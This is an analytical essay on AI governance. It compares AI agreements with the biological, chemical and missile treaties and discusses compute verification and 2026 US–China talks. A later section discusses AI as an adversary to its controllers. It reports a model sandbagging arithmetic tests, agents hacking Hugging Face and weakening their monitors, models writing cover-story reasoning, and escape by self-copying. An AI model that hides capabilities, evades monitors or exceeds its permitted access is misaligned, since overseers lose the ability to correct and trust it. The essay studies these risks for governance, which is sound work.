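People who disagree about an AI race often disagree about how much winning it would matter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a lead in AI does not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On that view, winning gains a country little, so modest inspections would be enough. But if AI can speed up AI research, a small lead might grow into a large one, and a government that expected this would want almost perfect inspections before it agreed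 to stop racing.

### The biological and chemical weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people to prepare anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials who doubted this had no right to inspect the plant.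 Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was running a similar programme until he visited American sites in December 1991. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The lack of inspections helped Soviet officials hide their own weapons and let them go on believing that their rival was cheating.

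The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists. The strictest covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and the loosest covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. Members must declare their stockpiles and the factories that handle listed chemicals, and inspectors visit to check these declarations. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons. OPCW (2023) reported that 72,304 tonnes had been destroyed in total, and that the treaty had 193 member states while four countries were still outside it.

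Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have broken it. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Six months later, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement. The treaty's members did not add Novichok agents to its lists until 2019.

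In both countries, inspectors confirmed the destruction of what the government had admitted to owning. Finding what a government hides is much harder. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has publicly used this power.

### Verification or low military value

The major powers may have signed these treaties because they had little to lose. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that biological weapons could harm the attacker's own side and were a weaker deterrent than nuclear weapons. They quote British analysts who thought biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". Chemical weapons had lost much of their value too. A 2023 editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, called the American stockpile "obsolete".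 Congress had told the Defense Department to destroy most of it in 1985, twelve years before the chemical weapons treaty took effect.

Chemical and biological weapons had both lost value for the major powers, although Soviet leaders evidently still thought biological weapons were worth spending a fortune on. This loss of value explains why governments signed the two treaties, but not why the chemical weapons treaty worked better than the biological one. Inspections are a better explanation, because they let a government that was destroying its chemical weapons see that its rivals were destroying theirs.

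The comparison still covers only two cases, and they differ in other ways. The Soviet Union broke the biological treaty during the Cold War and had collapsed before the chemical one took effect. Chemicals are also easier to inspect, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, while a laboratory can regrow a stock of bacteria from a single vial. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), governments would find it hard to agree on new duties under the biological treaty today.

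Emery-Xu and colleagues claim more broadly that there is no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They explain other apparent successes in the same way. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, when they had little use for them there. They limited missile defences in 1972, when these did not work well, and the United States left that treaty once the defences began to look workable.

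The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that major powers will sometimes accept intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, and each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for thirteen years. But both still had bombers and longer-range missiles that could reach the same targets. A government that gave up advanced AI would have no comparable substitute.

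### Whether treaties work

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, led the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically. One of the researchers told Nautilus that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

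Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report the worst results for the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

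The team also compared four treaty features. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

This fits the restraint game, although it seems to undermine the case for inspections. Catching a cheat lowers the cheat's payoff from 4 to 1 only if the other country responds. If nobody responds, the cheat keeps the 4. Russia, for example, protected the Syrian government in November 2017 by vetoing an extension of the inquiry that had blamed it for a sarin attack. A penalty clause does not guarantee a penalty either. *Punishing the violators?* (Erickson, 2019) studies when governments use sanctions and arms embargoes to enforce security norms, and notes that enforcement is often inconsistent.

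The review does not show that a new treaty on AI would fail. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers study the few for which they can find data. To compare very different outcomes, the review also measures how clearly each result differs from chance, which is a poor guide to the size of the effect. A treaty that slightly reduces the risk of a rare disaster could be well worth having and still show no effect. The Montreal Protocol, which most people regard as a success, has a form of enforcement, because members may not trade the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

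A more encouraging finding for a small agreement on AI is that treaties tended to have less effect the more countries took part in the negotiations, perhaps because negotiators weaken the terms until everybody can accept them. An agreement on frontier AI could start with two countries.

### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Countries sometimes hold back without a treaty. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas lists technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned even though many people at the time thought they were inevitable. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet, and several countries abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust.

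Maas thinks people underestimate how often countries abandon a technology, because the weapons countries built are better known than the projects they cancelled. Historians may also assume that a cancelled technology could never have worked, when officials dropped it because of the risk or a treaty.

That is a fair warning, but Maas's list probably makes restraint look easier than it is. It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous, and the flying shuttle, a simple weaving device that nobody was resisting because apparently nobody thought of it for thousands of years. A fair test would start with all the technologies that offered a large advantage at a given time and count how many were built. Maas does not do this, and he acknowledges that many of his cases need more work.

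The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to go ahead. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three of them:

- Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented most of the research.
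- Safety rules made nuclear power plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned nuclear power altogether.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethical rules kept companies from trying until they had tested several vaccines in the usual way.

AI Impacts also did not count the technologies that people did build, but Korzekwa sees a bigger problem in who would have profited. A cooler planet would benefit everybody, but nobody could charge everybody for it. The company or country deciding whether to go ahead may therefore have given up much less than $1 trillion. In the game, its payoff for racing alone was small. By contrast, AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create, and governments also expect military advantages.

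These histories show that people don't always build whatever is useful. Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators support them. But Maas points out that several conditions that helped in the past are weaker for AI. Many abandoned projects would have earned nothing until they were complete, whereas AI companies can sell each model on the way to a more dangerous one. Often a single institution also owned the whole abandoned project and could cancel it.

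### What inspectors could see

An AI agreement would probably limit computing power, because chips and buildings are the parts of AI that inspectors can find.

| What a country might hide | How inspectors could find it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | factory records and a register of every chip | smuggling, and chips sold before the register began |
| A large data centre | satellite images, power supply and cooling equipment | ordinary cloud companies have similar buildings |
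| A forbidden training run | records kept by the chips themselves | developers fear for their secrets |
| A better algorithm | informers and spies | it fits on a laptop |
| A small training run or a copied model | very little | a few hundred chips may be enough |

An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, counting the rest of the server and the cooling. The 29,000 chips that could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days therefore need about 40 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. Power use on that scale is hard to hide. But if algorithms keep improving as fast as they have, then after four years 360 chips could train an equally capable model, using no more electricity than a large office building.

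After finding a data centre, inspectors must still establish whether its work is permitted. If they visit each one on random days and always recognise a forbidden run when they see one, one visit a year has a 27% chance of falling within a run of 100 days. That is too low even for the easy version of the restraint game, in which inspectors must catch a third of cheats. Two visits raise the chance to 47%, and five raise it to 80%, which is just enough when winning is worth 10. But a country with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in 29 days, and five visits would then have only about a 34% chance of catching it. These figures are also too optimistic, because a visit near the end of a run may come too late to stop it.

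Inspectors would therefore need to watch continuously. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a researcher at Harvard University, proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could repeat small parts of the calculation to check whether the developer had described the training truthfully. This would work only for chips the inspectors know about, and rival governments have never tried it.

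Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why major powers may refuse close inspection. A country can let inspectors count its bombs without making them less powerful, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows which flaw it exploits. They also say that inspectors must discover a violation early enough for other countries to stop it before the violator gains a decisive advantage.

### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

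Because of these difficulties, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a system that asks much less of the strongest countries. They call it NPT+, after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has three parts:

- The few countries that have advanced AI agree to keep it from spreading, for example through export controls on chips.
- They accept some rules among themselves about how they use it.
- They compensate everybody else, for example by letting people use the models over the internet without receiving a copy.

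Nonproliferation is arguably the only kind of multilateral agreement on powerful military technology with a strong historical precedent. Major powers like such agreements because the agreements preserve their lead. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first. Inspectors can watch goods crossing borders instead of searching a superpower's laboratories.

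The system would work best against misuse by small states and criminals, as long as nobody published the models. It would do little about a race between its own members, which would include the United States and China. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that it would be enough only if the temptation to take risks eventually fades. This happened with nuclear weapons once each superpower could survive an attack and strike back, because an extra warhead then added little. If new AI models keep offering a large advantage, countries would need verified limits on development or a single international body that controls the most advanced AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which of the three approaches is most feasible.

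### Promising not to abuse a lead

A country might also calm a race by making it less terrible to lose. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could build powerful AI and still convince other countries that it would not use the technology to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that a rival might otherwise start a war to stop the United States from gaining overwhelming power. The danger exists even if AI could never provide such power, as long as the rival believes it could.

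In the restraint game, a country that restrains while its rival races gets 0. If a promise from the rival raised this to 2, the country would do better to stay behind than to join the race, where it would get 1. But it is hard to make such a promise credible. A leader who breaks a public promise loses some reputation, but that may seem trivial compared with the power to dominate the world. Officials who are sincere today may also change their minds or leave office.

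Patell and Guest therefore look at measures that would leave the United States worse off if it broke the promise, or unable to break it, such as training models to respect other countries' sovereignty. They think a credible promise would be very hard to make if everybody knew that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. It is easier while rivals are uncertain, because the promise then only has to reduce their fear enough to make war look like the worse choice. The promise also faces the problem of verification, because a rival would have to check that American models really had such training.

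### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Nuclear arms control was falling apart as the two governments began to talk seriously about AI. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February without a successor. The centre nevertheless thinks AI's effect on nuclear risk may be one of the more promising subjects for agreement.

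Some Americans wanted far more. In September, Sanders (2026) called on President Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments that month as part of a proposed slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed that proposal.

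Trump and Xi met in Washington later in September. Xi urged that AI remain "under human control", while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

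Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on overseas data centres took effect. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This went further than a statement by Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the new pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

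Neither China nor the United States has accepted a limit on developing AI. Their interest in superintelligence may be an early sign of shared fear, but Xi has spoken for safeguards more clearly than Trump has, and fear on only one side does not stop a race. The pledge on military decisions would be very hard to verify. An inspector in a command post could see an officer press a button but could not tell whether the officer had considered the machine's advice or just followed it.

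The incident channel can be useful without inspectors. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked if an AI system interfered with its nuclear command network, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). If American AI agents broke into a Chinese military network without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both governments would want Beijing to know that it was an accident. However, a government that had ordered the attack would also use the channel to call it an accident.

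## When the technology itself works against its controllers

In the cases so far, people who tried to control a technology had to outwit only other people. Soviet officials hid anthrax factories and smugglers hide chips, but anthrax and chips behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A sufficiently capable AI could itself be an adversary, working out what its controllers know and intend and changing its behaviour to defeat them.

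A few older technologies partly work against their controllers. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and the Slammer worm spread without anyone directing it. But bacteria cannot predict which drug doctors will try next, and Slammer could not pretend to be harmless while someone tested it.

An institution has to notice a danger, decide what to do and enforce the decision. An AI that planned against the institution could interfere with all three steps.

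An AI model could escape its controllers' notice by hiding what it can do. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet some multiplication problems, along with a document explaining that developers would remove the arithmetic skills of any model that scored above 50%. The model's score fell from 99% to 34%. The document gave the model an obvious reason to fail, and getting sums wrong is much easier than concealing a talent for hacking. But the testers could recognise the deception only because they knew how well the model did when it had no reason to fail. Inspectors weighing uranium don't need such a comparison, because its weight doesn't depend on what they plan to do about it.

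An AI could also influence the people who control it. The evidence for this is thinner, but people already resist losing a model they like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and within about a day the company said it would bring the old model back for paying customers. There is no evidence that GPT-4o planned this, but an AI with the goal of continuing to run could slant its advice to officials when they ask whether it or a rival model is safe.

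Enforcement becomes harder if the AI can copy itself to other computers. Officials would then find it as hard to recall as a model that anyone can download, and the copies might move whenever somebody found one.

These abilities fix the weakest part of the argument that a controllable AI cannot be dangerous. Mythos 5 was dangerous and the US government had it switched off, but nothing suggests it resisted. For an AI that does resist, the argument can go as follows.

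1. An AI that expects people to restrict it if they see that it is dangerous has a reason to hide the danger until they can no longer stop it.
2. If it is capable enough, it will succeed.
3. If it also improves quickly, it will go from harmless to unstoppable before an institution can respond to whatever signs it did see.

On this view, an AI that appears to be under control is either too weak to threaten anyone or waiting.

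This version is hard to test because it treats obedience as a possible sign of danger, so an AI could never prove it wrong by behaving well. People can test it only if clumsy attempts at concealment come before successful ones, as they have so far. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote, in reasoning that investigators could read, that the attack was out of bounds. How long such warnings will continue depends on how fast AI improves.

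### The intelligence explosion

In a 1965 paper quoted by Gizmodo, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". People often leave out his proviso that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell us how to control it.

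In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this idea into an equation, which a reading group's guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Bostrom calls the point at which most of the effort comes from the AI itself the crossover. After that, a smarter AI puts in more effort, which makes it smarter again. The outcome depends on what happens to recalcitrance. Suppose the effort is proportional to the AI's intelligence:

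| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Growth after the crossover |
|---|---|
| doubles | the same gain every year |
| stays the same | intelligence doubles at regular intervals |
| halves | each doubling takes half as long as the one before |

If the first doubling of an AI's intelligence took a year and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, its intelligence would become infinite after two years. A real AI would run out of chips, electricity or good ideas before then, but it could still change enormously in less time than the EU took to pass the AI Act.

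Bostrom thought that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent, would probably stay level or fall once AI reached human level, partly because a new AI could quickly read everything people have written and use more hardware. *Superintelligence 6* questions this because developers will probably have used up such easy gains by then. They already train models on much of the internet.

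The guide also shows why most feedback is too weak to cause an explosion. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their time searching. Google's work as a whole would speed up by only 0.05%. AI that writes code gives its developers a much bigger boost, but the same limit applies. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

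Bostrom distinguished three speeds at which AI might go from human level to superintelligence, meaning far beyond human ability in practically every field.

| Takeoff | Duration | What institutions could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | decades or centuries | pass laws, negotiate treaties, set up new regulators and correct their mistakes |
| Moderate | months or years | use standing powers, tighten limits they have already agreed, make hurried deals between a few governments |
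| Fast | minutes, hours or days | rely on shutdown systems and physical limits that are already in place |

Krakovna compared a takeoff over several years with COVID-19 and called it slow, but it would be moderate on this scale. Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. In a fast takeoff, an order might come too late even if a company obeyed it in five hours, as Anthropic did. The five-second trading pause of 2010 is a better model because it required no human decision at the time.

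In a moderate takeoff, institutions would have time to act but little time to learn. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would have to settle major questions, such as the rights of digital beings, far faster than human institutions are designed to work. There would be no time for the long deliberation or slow trial and error through which most regulation improves.

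### Hanson and Yudkowsky on how sudden and how local

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast AI would bring change and how many people would share in it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts they exchanged in 2008 and a live debate from 2011.

Yudkowsky expected something like "a brain in a box in a basement": one small team builds an AI that can rewrite its own code and soon surpasses everybody else. He pointed out that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. He also thought the gains would stay with one AI, because AI programs of the time were built so differently that they could hardly share what they had learned. "You can't count on warning, or time to react," he wrote. In a nuclear reactor where each generation of neutrons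 is just 1.0006 times the size of the last, for example, output can double in a tenth of a second.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to take over the world by using its tools to make better tools. Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and used its own inventions to make more. It lost most of its funding a few years later and never became radically more productive. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, which a small, isolated group cannot supply. The inventors of farming and industry did not take over the world either, because other people copied and traded with them. Hanson still thought Yudkowsky's scenario had a small chance of happening and that somebody should work on it.

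The dispute matters to institutions because suddenness determines how long they have to act, and locality determines how many parties they must deal with. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a government would need to stop only one team, but would have to find it in time. In Hanson's, it would have years to act but would have to restrain a whole industry.

Modern AI has not closely matched either prediction. It is built in giant data centres, and models get their knowledge from human writing, much as Hanson thought machines would have to. Companies also copy one another's methods and stay within months of each other. But a few firms have moved ahead of everyone else with methods that work across many fields, and they keep their strongest models to themselves. Their lead may therefore be larger than it appears from their public products.

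### Signs of acceleration in 2026

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published this loss for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code.

The evaluation group METR analysed the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is a natural logarithm, as it normally is, the number of options the model is in effect choosing between at each step used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

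AI did not become seven times as capable, or start improving seven times as fast in every respect. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Loss can also change without a matching change in capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

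The break could partly be an error. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

If the acceleration is real, AI may have helped cause it, but the cause may also be more ordinary. The pseudonymous forum writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power at once. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, progress should slow again once that backlog is used up, whereas it should not slow if AI is speeding up its own development.

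Other measures have sped up less dramatically. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a forum thread that began in 2024, another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have each had one roughly twofold speed-up, at different times. If the switch to reasoning models caused both, Anthropic's speed-up can be explained without AI doing research.

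Even a doubling in the pace of development would halve the time an institution has to respond, and measurements of AI capabilities may get worse when institutions most need them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to use loss, together with other measurements, to slow themselves down. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which each company would stop at agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's figures in reply and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But a cap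 on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

### Doubts inside the companies

More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios for a report published on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests".

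They described two causes. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards success, so a more capable model also gets better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around its safeguards. The second is that researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced models now sometimes show no reasoning or write a "cover story" for whoever is checking. If this is right, people are already losing the kind of warning that the Hugging Face agents left behind. OpenAI has also disclosed that some of its agents weakened the systems that monitored them.

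The sources are anonymous, and neither company has published the tests the sources described, so outsiders cannot tell how often the models resist control or how hard anyone tried to contain them. Employees who worry most may also be the most willing to talk. But the sources have seen the models, and the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks.

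Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another option under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would leave an AI that resists control where it could do the most to improve itself. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

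### Power depends on more than intelligence

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies, rather than to a separate species. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world, which depends on what people connect it to and let it do. For example, even a highly capable model cannot run a hospital without access to the hospital's computers.

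In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues apply this to the speed of change. AI may discover drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless people reform them. They criticise some of AI's strongest opponents for sharing the industry's belief that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks where success is easy to check, where it has improved quickly. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

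Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that an AI could take over an economy within days. It is less reassuring about the companies that build AI, because they don't have to wait for hospitals or ministries to adopt it. They use their own models first, on their own computers, to do AI research. Success at hacking is also easy to check, since an attacker either gets in or doesn't, so an AI could learn to escape while it was still bad at writing research papers. And slow adoption is only a temporary safeguard, because businesses want to give useful systems more access.

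Kapoor and colleagues do not rely on slow adoption alone. They plan regular tests for early signs of AI automating its own research, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence. Resilience does not depend on the AI's good behaviour. For example, a patched server is just as hard to break into when the AI attacking it has lied about its abilities.

### Chips, electricity and people who can say stop

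An AI needs chips and electricity to run, and until it escapes, both belong to people whom a government can order to switch it off. This dependence is the best argument against the idea that intelligence alone makes an AI uncontrollable. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the attack faded as their runs ended.

An AI needs far less hardware to keep running than to train a more capable successor. The thirteen H100 chips that can hold a model as large as Kimi K2 use roughly 18 kilowatts, as much as fourteen American homes, which wouldn't stand out on an electricity bill. Training the successor could take tens of thousands of chips, which are much easier to detect. An escaped AI might therefore be able to hide for a long time but struggle to start an intelligence explosion, unless it could earn or steal enough money to rent a great deal of computing power.

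Developers can make it harder for an AI to escape by limiting in advance how much data can leave the data centre. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can send out a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the same transfer would take 100 days. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025, mainly to stop thieves, but they would also slow an AI trying to copy itself out. They would fail if the AI found a way round them or persuaded an employee to lift them.

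The people in charge must also want to stop the AI. A company may suspect that its model is hiding something but keep running it because a rival is close behind. The government may hesitate too if hospitals or armies depend on the model. An order from outside the company helps when the company won't stop on its own, but officials need to know that there is something to stop, and the AI or its developer may be their only source of information.

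### Governments with AI of their own

Governments can also use AI to work faster. A regulator could have it read incident reports overnight, search a company's records for signs of tampering, or draft an emergency order. This would help regulators notice dangers sooner. It would speed up decisions less, because legislatures spend much of their time getting people with different interests to agree, and a quickly written draft does not resolve those differences.

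Officials would also have to trust the AI they used. The best available model might come from the company under investigation, and might share the faults of the model it was checking. Officials could instead use an older, weaker model that people have good reason to trust. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this approach in *AI Control* (2023), where GPT-3.5 looked for deliberately hidden flaws in code written by GPT-4, and people reviewed a few of the most suspicious cases. This works well only while the weaker model can still interpret what the stronger one is doing. If companies keep models far more powerful than anything a regulator can use, the gap may become too large for this to work. Giving government evaluators access to internal models would narrow the gap, but Congress has not yet required this.

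### Control before the escape threshold

These replies show that before an AI learns to evade people, it must pass through a period in which they own its hardware, limit its access and can switch it off, but none shows that people could regain control afterward. So if an AI can reach the escape threshold, control has to be in place before it does.

This is nearly true by definition, but it has practical consequences once an AI can hide its progress. Let *e* be the escape threshold, *r* the rate at which AI improves, *T* an institution's response time and *s* the amount by which tests understate what the AI can do. The institution must start before the measured capability reaches

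*e* − *rT* − *s*

Suppose a response takes six months and tests understate capability by 5 points on the Epoch index. If capability rises 14 points a year, the institution must start responding when the measured score is at least 12 points below the threshold. If progress doubles in speed, it must start at least 19 points below. Faster institutions can start later, but even an instant response must allow for the 5 points the tests miss.

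Nobody knows *e* or *s*, so no official can calculate the right moment to act. Waiting for an AI to resist openly is the riskiest choice, since an AI would have little reason to reveal itself before it could win. The controls also have to cover the place where a model would first reach the threshold, probably inside the company training it. The models that worried the staff who spoke to Axios, for example, have never been released.
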